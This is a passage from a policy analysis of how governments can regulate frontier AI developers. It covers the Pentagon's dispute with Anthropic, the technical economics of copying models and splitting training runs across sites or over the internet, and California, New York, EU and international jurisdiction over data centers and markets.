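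Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other by two votes to one.

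The courts reached different results partly because the laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the law in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person" who might. The D.C. Circuit therefore didn't require evidence of hostile intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company couldn't change the model after delivery. The majority also found that the department had skipped required steps before the designation, but called this a harmless error. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

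Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive.

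In September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The day after Anthropic's stock market debut, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He argued that weapons developers make up much of the military's supply chain and need software they can use for weapons (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). The same article reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

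Anthropic has kept growing despite the designation, which Leicht had feared would badly damage its business. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, although nobody knows how much higher it would have been without the dispute. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defense work but didn't persuade it to drop its limits, and investors still bought the shares. Exclusion from one government's contracts is a much weaker sanction than losing access to chips or banks.

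Seventeen former national security officials warned that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also argued that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if a safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them excluded. A Trump-aligned think tank that backed the Pentagon cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

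The officials' warning applies more strongly to the power to stop a company from leaving. The president decides when to use export controls and IEEPA, and could use them to support a safety regulator or against a developer whose safety policies he dislikes. A company that can't leave has to rely on the courts for protection, which can be slow. Anthropic waited almost six months to win in California, while the June export order took its two best models offline immediately.

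## What can move: trained models and training split across sites

A developer can copy a trained model to another country in minutes. It can also divide a training run among sites hundreds of kilometers apart without moving any chips, so each state that hosts a site has less power over the run. But serving a model to millions of people still takes large data centers, and a training run divided among American sites remains under American law.

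### Copying a model and running it

A 10 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) connection, which an ordinary business can buy, can transfer a one-trillion-parameter model's terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes.

Anyone who has the model's weights can run it on a small scale with fairly little hardware. A standard Nvidia rack like those described in Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) has more than 14 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model many times over. But a rack can handle only a limited number of requests at once, so a developer with millions of users needs a great many racks. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running an open-weight model at scale takes specialized computing that most people can't afford, even though anyone can download the weights.

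Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each use about a third of AI's power. If that was true of the roughly 5 gigawatts that American AI data centers used in late 2025, inference took about 1.7 gigawatts. A developer that sent its model abroad would need its share of that capacity there to keep its customers.

A developer could spread the computing it uses to answer users over many medium-sized sites, because copies of a model that serve different users don't need to communicate with each other. The sites needn't be close to the users either, so a developer could easily serve Germany from Norway. Epoch AI estimates that spreading sites around the eastern United States would save users at most about 25 milliseconds, while they often wait seconds for an answer to begin.

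An unfinished training run can move too. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a record of the run's state, so that they can restart after a hardware fault. A checkpoint is larger than the finished model because it includes extra numbers that the training software stores for each parameter. At 14 bytes per parameter, a common figure, a checkpoint of the same model would take about three hours to send. If a regulator stopped the run halfway, the developer would lose only the work since the last checkpoint, provided it had another site with enough free chips. Few developers have a gigawatt of idle data center capacity, so they would usually have to take the chips from other work.

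### How developers divide a training run

Developers mostly use data parallelism to divide a run among distant sites. It works like this:

1. Each site holds a full copy of the model and receives a different part of the next batch of training text.
2. Each site calculates its gradient, the set of small changes to the parameters that would improve the model's predictions on that text.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
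4. Every site makes the same averaged change, so all the copies are identical again, and the next batch begins.

The third step, synchronization, is the difficult one over long distances. The chips may have to wait for it, and the amount of data grows with the size of the model. Other ways to divide a run, such as splitting the calculations within each layer, need much more communication, so developers normally keep them inside one site.

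Epoch AI worked out whether data parallelism could support a 10-gigawatt training run. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data center beside each one. Many of these plants sit idle most of the year. The one with the most spare capacity, at Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could. A 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the sites.

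The sites would hold about 51,000 racks of Nvidia chips. In 100 days they could perform about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4 in the largest training run known when Epoch wrote. Epoch assumed a model of 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Larger batches mean fewer synchronizations, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves the gradient. Epoch put that size at 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million batches, or one every 4.8 seconds. It allowed 5% of that time, just under 250 ms, for synchronization, so that splitting the run across sites would lengthen it by at most five days.

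Synchronization takes time for two reasons:

- Light needs about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a signal takes 24 ms to go around the ring.
- The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.15 million gigabits. At 6 million Gbps, or 6 petabits per second (Pbps), sending it takes about 190 ms.

The total is about 215 ms. The developer could keep some of this from slowing training by sending parts of the gradient while the chips are still calculating the rest.

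The batch size is the least certain assumption. Epoch extrapolated it from published research, and it is about 17 times the largest batch that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. If the useful limit were half as high, each batch would take 2.4 seconds and synchronization would add about 9% to the training time instead of 4.5%, which would still be manageable.

### What the network costs

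Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. It estimates that building the data centers would cost $90 billion, because builders charge about $12 million per megawatt of IT power and it counts 7.7 of the 10 gigawatts as IT power. The racks would cost about another $150 billion. The network would therefore add less than 0.5% to the cost of construction and less than 0.2% to the combined $240 billion.

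The real network would probably cost much more, because Epoch's breakdown doesn't list transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each of the 23 links would need about 7,500 channels of 800 Gbps, with a transceiver at both ends, or about 345,000 transceivers for the whole ring. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would cost around $3.5 billion. Including them would make the network more than nine times as expensive, but still under 2% of the total cost.

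### Tests and existing networks

On a much smaller scale, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run was more than 96% as fast as the run in Chicago alone. Each site combined its own gradients before sending anything, which greatly reduced traffic between the sites, and the software sent the data in pieces while the chips kept working.

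A signal took 21 ms to make a round trip between the two sites, about twice the theoretical minimum for that distance. If signals in Epoch's ring were slower by the same factor, synchronization would take about 240 ms, still just within the limit. However, the test used less than a thousandth as many chips as Epoch's example, and NVIDIA sells the equipment it tested.

Microsoft has built a network for much larger training runs. Its announcement, *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, describes a dedicated fiber link between its Fairwater sites in those two places, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* The Atlanta site opened in October 2025, and Microsoft plans to connect more sites. Microsoft says it had to spread the work across sites because of the availability of land and power. The announcement gives no training speeds to compare with NVIDIA's.

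Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year, partly by reusing cables it already owned. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. That is about 25 times Epoch's estimate of the cost of a whole network, though Microsoft's fiber presumably carries much more than training traffic.

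Other developers already split training runs across data centers. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, but the distances between the sites aren't public. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* describes how Google keeps one copy of a model in each large group of its chips and uses data parallelism between the groups.

Even so, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer one large campus when they can get the power. A divided run has more links that can fail and needs more complicated software. The developer also has to get permits in many places, and a future training method might require more communication than long-distance links can handle. Epoch expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and divided runs above 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI and EPRI, a power industry research institute, forecast that the largest runs will probably draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts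 by 2030. Frontier developers could therefore be dividing runs routinely within a few years, mainly because a grid connection for several gigawatts is hard to get.

### Which governments could still stop the run

If a developer trains a model at one site in Indiana, Indiana can stop the run by closing the site. In Epoch's example, no single state could stop the run. Each site has between 3% and 8% of the capacity, and some states have several sites, but no state has more than a quarter of the total. The table groups the sites by state, using Epoch's coordinates for the power plants. The last column assumes that a state closes its sites on the first day of a 100-day run and that the sites in other states continue at full speed.

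| State | Sites | Share of capacity | Length of the run without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 6 | 24% | 131 days |
| Pennsylvania | 5 | 20% | 125 days |
| Georgia | 4 | 17% | 121 days |
| Maryland | 2 | 11% | 112 days |
| New Jersey | 2 | 9% | 110 days |
| Ohio, Virginia, Wisconsin, South Carolina | 1 each | 4% to 7% each | 104 to 108 days |

Illinois could delay the run by a month, which would cost the developer about $1 billion at the invented monthly value used earlier. That is still enough to make the developer accept an inspection or a reporting duty. If Illinois demanded that it abandon the run, however, the developer would do better to finish the run elsewhere. Illinois would also have about $21 billion of the developer's buildings and plant in the state. A state therefore loses most of its leverage over the model but keeps much of its leverage over the property.

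The federal government loses no power, because all 23 sites are in the United States and one order to the developer would cover them all. It would also have few developers to deal with, since Pilz and Heim told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for frontier training, even when they divide it among sites. Dividing a run therefore shifts power from the states to the federal government. This matters a good deal now because the states are passing AI safety laws while the federal government is mostly trying to speed up data center construction.

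### Training with less communication

The federal government would lose some control if developers split training runs between countries, but the amount of data in Epoch's example would be difficult to send across an ocean. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries 200,000 Gbps, a thirtieth of the bandwidth that Epoch's ring needs. Sending the gradient through it would take almost six seconds, longer than processing the batch.

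Google DeepMind has developed a method called DiLoCo that needs far less bandwidth. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps before contacting the others. The sites then work out how far their copies have moved on average:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_old is the parameters at the last synchronization, θ_m is the parameters that site m has now, and the sum runs over all the sites. The software uses Δ to update the shared model, and the sites continue training from the updated model. If they synchronize every 100 steps, they exchange about a hundredth as much data as they would by synchronizing after every step.

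In the original method, every site still had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) removes that requirement. A central program updates the model once a minimum number of sites have sent their results, and a site that drops out can rejoin later with the current parameters. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. In a separate comparison, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training.

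Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with hardware faults. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. The chips spent 40% of their time on useful work when they trained as a single group and 80% when they trained as eight independent groups. The same design would limit the damage if a government closed one site. The other sites would keep training, as they would after a hardware failure, but the lost capacity wouldn't come back.

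If the bandwidth requirement grew in proportion to model size, a one-trillion-parameter model would need roughly 170 to 420 Gbps, at most about 0.2% of the MAREA cable's capacity. A developer could therefore probably split a training run between Virginia and Spain. Google has reported splitting a run only within the United States, with a model far smaller than frontier models. But NVIDIA already sells networking equipment for linking data centers "across cities, nations and continents", according to insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025).

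DiLoCo saves bandwidth but uses compute less efficiently. Going from one site to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). On that trend, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute for the same result. Google's benchmark scores suggest a smaller loss, but a small difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in compute. A developer with $240 billion of data centers would probably rather spend a few billion on fiber than waste almost half its compute, so DiLoCo makes most sense where enough fiber isn't available.

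Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to divide between sites. The model attempts a problem many times, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Sites can generate attempts with a model a few updates old, so they don't need a fast connection. The startup Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way with more than 800 machines connected over the internet. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model, so about 80% of the computing could happen almost anywhere. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of training, developers can do more of a training run abroad.

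A foreign site helps a developer defy the US government only if it is big enough to finish the training run. The developer in the previous section had 28% of its computing outside the United States after two years of expansion. If the government shut down the developer's American sites on the first day of a 100-day run, the foreign sites would need almost a year to complete the run alone. The government could also object to the weights being abroad at all, since it has already used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's models.

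### Training over the public internet

Some startups want to train models without large data centers by connecting many people's computers over ordinary internet connections. If this worked for frontier models, data centers, power and chips would limit where those models can be developed much less. Progress has been quick, but these training runs are still tiny compared with frontier ones.

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. The scale of these internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

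Plain data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second. But developers can reduce the bandwidth needed by combining DiLoCo with compression, and Epoch thinks this could work at frontier scale.

The harder problem is getting enough computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a peak speed that would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the runs behind the previous generation of frontier models. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin, about $30 billion, could manage around 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That was the size of a frontier run in 2025, but if runs grow fivefold each year, the largest would be about 20 times bigger by late 2028. Frontier developers have little reason to train over the internet, because they can afford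 data centers that do it more efficiently. Epoch concludes that internet training is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

Two runs published in 2026 are consistent with this. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1,000 times fewer than Grok 4. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips. The finished model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama.

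Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, came closer to pooling ordinary machines. They trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributed computers, most of them with consumer graphics chips, and participants came and went throughout. The system was 63% as efficient as a conventional data center. By the same rule, however, training Grok 4 used almost 20,000 times as much compute.

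Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven parts, and each computer held only one, so no participant had the complete weights. A government that wanted to secure or recall the model couldn't do so by approaching one participant, but it could still approach Pluralis Research, the company that organized the run and operated the service that admitted new computers.

### Cheaper training below the frontier

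Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, which is usually called algorithmic progress. Smaller data centers can therefore gradually reproduce capabilities that once required the largest ones. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it is 27 times lower after three years. A capability that first needed a one-gigawatt site would then need about 37 megawatts, with the same hardware and the same length of training run.

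The rate is quite uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes an enormous difference over three years:

| Compute needed halves every | Annual improvement | Power needed after three years, starting from 1 gigawatt |
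|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 168 MW |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 44 MW |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 37 MW |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 7 MW |

These estimates are based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to the abilities a safety regulator worries about. The average may also be too optimistic for small developers if some improvements work best in very large training runs.

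Better chips further reduce the power needed. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress each year, that would cut a one-gigawatt requirement to about 13 megawatts after three years. That is close to the 10-megawatt threshold in Pilz and Heim's 2023 count of data centers, so a developer would have far more countries to choose from than if it needed a gigawatt.

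A developer that wants to stay at the frontier still needs more power, because frontier developers have so far used these improvements to train better models rather than to save power. The power used by the largest training runs has grown 2.2-fold a year. If that continued, a developer with a one-gigawatt run today would need about 11 gigawatts in three years to keep its position. A government with the sites for such runs on its territory would still have leverage over the newest models, but less and less over anyone content to train a model as good as today's.

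Internet training could eventually produce such models too. If internet runs kept growing 20-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, they would close a 1,000-fold gap with today's frontier in about 20 months. That would take well over 100 times as much computing as they use now, and 20-fold growth gets much harder to sustain as the networks get larger. If the runs didn't grow, algorithmic progress alone would close the gap in a little over six years.

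## Which government has power over which site

Most of the largest AI data centers are in American states that have no law on frontier AI safety. California, New York and Illinois have such laws but few of the big sites. Many of the developers' customers are in those three states, and most developers have their headquarters in California. A government can gain power over a developer through the place where the computing happens, through the company itself or through its customers, so three different governments can have power over a single model.

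### Where the sites are

Epoch AI's database covered 99 large AI data centers in late November 2026, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Texas had 15 of them, Ohio and Virginia had seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa had four each. These appear to be the five states with the most sites, which would mean that California, New York and Illinois had at most four each. The five largest sites, with 28% of the total power, were in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

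The database misses more than half of the world's AI computing and probably misses small and old sites most often. California has many such sites, so its share of all AI computing may be higher than its share of the large sites.

Speed explains this pattern better than safety laws do. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write that American developers avoid political and bureaucratic obstacles by picking friendly states, often far from large cities. Projects move fast in Texas but not in California. Safety laws can't explain much of the pattern, since Amazon began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024, well over a year before California passed its safety law.

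In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. China had 14% and the European Union less than 5%. All the publicly reported major AI data centers in Europe combined seem to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site alone. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI site in operation.

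At the growth rate given earlier, the world's AI computing capacity would have grown about sixfold between the May 2025 estimate and November 2026, so most of today's capacity is newer than the estimate. The United States' share would have fallen to about 54% if it got half of the new capacity, or risen to 79% if it got 80%. The very largest known sites are all American, which makes the higher figure more plausible, but Epoch also finds American sites more easily than Chinese ones.

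### What the state laws attach to

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies based on what they have trained and how much they earn. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law has no specific wording about activity in California (DLA Piper, 2025), so a training run in Abilene, Texas, counts the same as one in San Jose.

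California law requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. This last duty extends the law to models that the company never sells, wherever the chips are.

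The law doesn't let California inspect a data center or halt a training run, and its fines are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026), which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

A court would still want some connection between California and the company before enforcing SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta clearly have one, because their headquarters are in the state. If one of them moved to Austin, its Californian staff and customers would probably be enough. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states. But that ban was tied to sales within California, and SB 53 is not. A developer in Texas with no Californian customers or staff would have a much better case for ignoring the law.

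SB 53 also overrides any California city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A county that hosts a large data center therefore can't add its own rules of this kind.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same computing threshold. National Law Review reports that Governor Kathy Hochul also negotiated a $500 million revenue threshold to match California's. Unlike SB 53, the act requires a connection to the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that it applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer with no data center there presumably still deploys a model in the state if New Yorkers can use it, so it would have to cut off its New York customers to avoid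 the act.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and made a required payment, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). It must renew the statement every two years and whenever the model changes owner. This looks a little like the offshore regime, in which a platform may not operate without an accepted safety case, but New York requires developers to file a statement rather than persuade a regulator that their models are safe. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

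Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. It also applies to developers above a size threshold and to their business in the state, wherever they train their models.

A developer therefore can't avoid these laws by training in Texas. Texas and Ohio have power over land, electricity and air permits for the sites they host, but they have no comparable law about the models developers train there.

### The European Union's power over its market

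The European Union (EU) has very little of the world's AI computing capacity, but it can threaten a developer with heavier penalties than any of these states can. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect its weights. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

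The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can go through several steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents about the model.
2. If they are not enough, it evaluates the model itself, and can demand access to it for this purpose.
3. It asks the developer to comply with the act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
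4. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher.

At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would earn $68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

The main gap is that these duties apply when a developer puts a model on the market, and generally not when it uses the model only for internal work, unless that work is essential to a product it sells or affects people's rights. A developer could train a powerful model in Texas and use it for its own research for a year before it had any duties to the Commission. California, by contrast, would receive summaries of the developer's risk assessments during that year.

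| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
| Required link to the place | None stated | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model there | The model is on the EU market |
| Models for internal use only | Covered | Covered if the developer builds or runs them in New York | Mostly not covered |
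| What the developer risks | Up to $1 million per violation | No right to operate in the state without filing | Withdrawal of the model, fines of up to 3% of revenue |

### Customers compared with sites

Customers have an advantage over data centers in tying a developer to a country, because the developer can't move them. It can build its next site outside Germany, but Germany's companies and consumers will stay. A market also doesn't lose its value in five years, as chips do.

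Some figures from the Carnegie study suggest that customers matter more than sites to the companies that build data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center over twelve years of operation and estimated that it would be worth about $10 billion. A year's delay would cost its owner $543 million, about 5.5% of that value. A 5% increase in revenue would raise the value by 8.5%. If a fall in revenue had an equally large effect, losing a market that supplied 3.2% of revenue would cost the owner as much as a year's delay, and losing 15% of revenue would cost about a quarter of the site's value.

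But that calculation assumes that the owner can't sell the computing to anyone else. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the EU and is short of computing, as most developers now are. If it left the EU, it could use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere. If those customers paid 10% less, leaving would cost it $1 billion a year rather than $10 billion. In a glut, with half its chips idle, it would lose nearly all of the $10 billion, saving only some electricity costs.

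Hosting a data center gives a government more leverage when computing is scarce, because a developer that loses the site can't easily rent another. If the construction boom ended in overcapacity, replacements would be easier to rent. Texas would then lose some leverage, while a government with many customers and few sites, like the EU, would gain some.

Companies sometimes give up a market because of a rule. In 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also administer the RAISE Act, began requiring a license for virtual currency businesses that serve New Yorkers. Several companies, including the exchange Kraken, left the state. Coinbase, a larger American exchange, stayed and got its license in 2017. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. These examples suggest that companies are most likely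 to stay in a market when it brings in a lot of revenue and the rule costs little to follow. The frontier safety laws are mostly cheap for companies of this size to follow.

A government that shuts out a model also hurts its own people. If the Commission withdrew a model that European hospitals and banks relied on, they would complain to the Commission as well as to the developer. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists being an indispensable customer as one way a country can gain leverage, but warns that this leverage may work only once, because suppliers then reduce their dependence on that country.

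Where a developer's customers are is probably the stronger basis for rules about models on sale, at least for a market as large as the EU or California, but it is a weak basis for rules about training. By the time a developer releases a model to the public, it may have used the model internally for months, and someone may already have stolen the weights. If the developer has published the weights, no regulator can recall the copies.

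### Jurisdiction over a site abroad

International law gives a government two main grounds for regulating a data center. The territorial principle lets it regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. If Microsoft runs a data center in Ireland, both Ireland and the United States can claim authority over it.

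In 2013 American investigators served a warrant on Microsoft for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant didn't extend to data in Ireland. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that this law lets American law enforcement demand data that an American company holds, wherever the data center is. But it gives no general power to stop a training run.

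Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider territorial jurisdiction the easiest kind to enforce, and every state has it, however small. The United States also has jurisdiction over most of the developers, and the EU has jurisdiction over a market they want to sell in. A small country with neither advantage might still be able to set rules for the computing on its soil, so the researchers checked which countries had any. They listed every region where six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, offered services in October 2023, and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent there.

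A census found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered AI chips. The United States and China had 49 of the 101. Only 15 other countries had chips good enough for training, and the census groups them with the two leaders as the Compute North. Another 13 countries had older chips better suited to inference (the Compute South), and the rest of the world had none (the Compute Desert). The census didn't measure how many chips each region had, and it left out Google's own chips. It therefore shows where a government has something to regulate, but gives little indication of how much.

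According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a later count by the same Oxford group found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. In that work, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three questions about a country's control of AI computing: how much of it is on the country's territory, what nationality the data centers' owners are, and what nationality the chip suppliers are. A country can have a lot of AI computing on its territory while foreign companies own the data centers and supply the chips.

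Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) address the second question in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* To find data center projects outside the United States, they ran the same query for 193 countries in Perplexity, an AI search tool, then read the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

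| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% or less |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but many of the most expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government may have a legal claim over about 76% of the total. The same calculation gives 80% for AI data centers.

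These figures are rough, because more than a third of the investment had no identified operator and there was little information on China. The 54% also covers large data centers in general, and the American share of AI computing was higher. In the Carnegie figures, 75% was in the United States, 14% in China and 11% elsewhere. If American companies operated none of China's share and 56% of the 11%, the US government would have power over about 81% of the total. If they also operated all the AI projects with no known operator, it would have power over 84%. The missing data therefore makes little difference to the total, because so much of the computing is in the United States.

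A legal claim does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that the result depends on whether the company cooperates, what the host country does and what the two governments have agreed. The sample also ends before the large Gulf projects of 2025. But there is other good evidence that American operators dominate. The United States accounts for an estimated 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, according to the World Bank.

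### A site in the Emirates and a site in Malaysia

Suppose an American cloud company runs a 100-megawatt data center near Abu Dhabi and rents it to an American developer. Under the Carnegie study's assumptions, the site would bring in nearly $200 million a month.

The Emirati government can inspect the site, tax it and demand data under local law. It can also direct the state-owned utilities, so it could cut the power within a day, and the operator would immediately start losing revenue. It would gain much less by seizing the site, because the operator could withdraw its engineers and software and the developer could stop sending new versions of its models. Any models still running there would soon be out of date.

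The US government licensed the chips and can refuse to license their replacements. A refusal would take years to have its full effect, but the US government can also give orders to the operator and the developer because both are American companies. It can't send inspectors to the site without the Emirates' consent.

The operator knows who rents the chips, how many and for how long, and it can suspend a customer within minutes. It usually can't tell what a model can do. If Abu Dhabi and Washington gave it opposite orders, it would probably obey Washington, which has power over the whole company. Abu Dhabi can take away only the site, so if the site is 5% of the company's capacity, the company would lose 5%.

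The developer has the least to lose because it can copy its model to another site and delete it from this one in well under an hour. However, it needs unused chips at the other site and may still owe rent on this one.

The United Arab Emirates could easily impose an inspection that cost the operator $5 million a year, as long as the US government didn't object. If the Emirates demanded a copy of the model's weights, the developer would probably leave rather than hand them over, and the US government would probably forbid the transfer anyway.

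Malaysia differs because of who runs its sites. In October 2023, the six cloud companies in the Oxford census together had one region there with AI chips, all of an old type. Epoch AI now lists two large AI data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor, Nusajaya and Kempas, both belonging to DayOne, which has its headquarters in Singapore. The US government can't give DayOne orders on the basis of nationality. If the developer renting the site is American, the US government can still act through the developer. If the developer is Chinese, it can act only through its control over chips, and under the November 2026 rule DayOne needs a license for new ones. Malaysia has the same territorial powers over every site, so it has relatively more influence over sites like these than over those that Amazon or Microsoft runs.

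### Speed and security abroad

A company that builds abroad doesn't necessarily lose much money. The Carnegie model ranks ten countries, mostly by how soon a data center can start operating. The figures are averages of sites on the grid and sites that start on gas, and time is counted from when the developer has its permits and a confirmed source of power.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
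|---|---|
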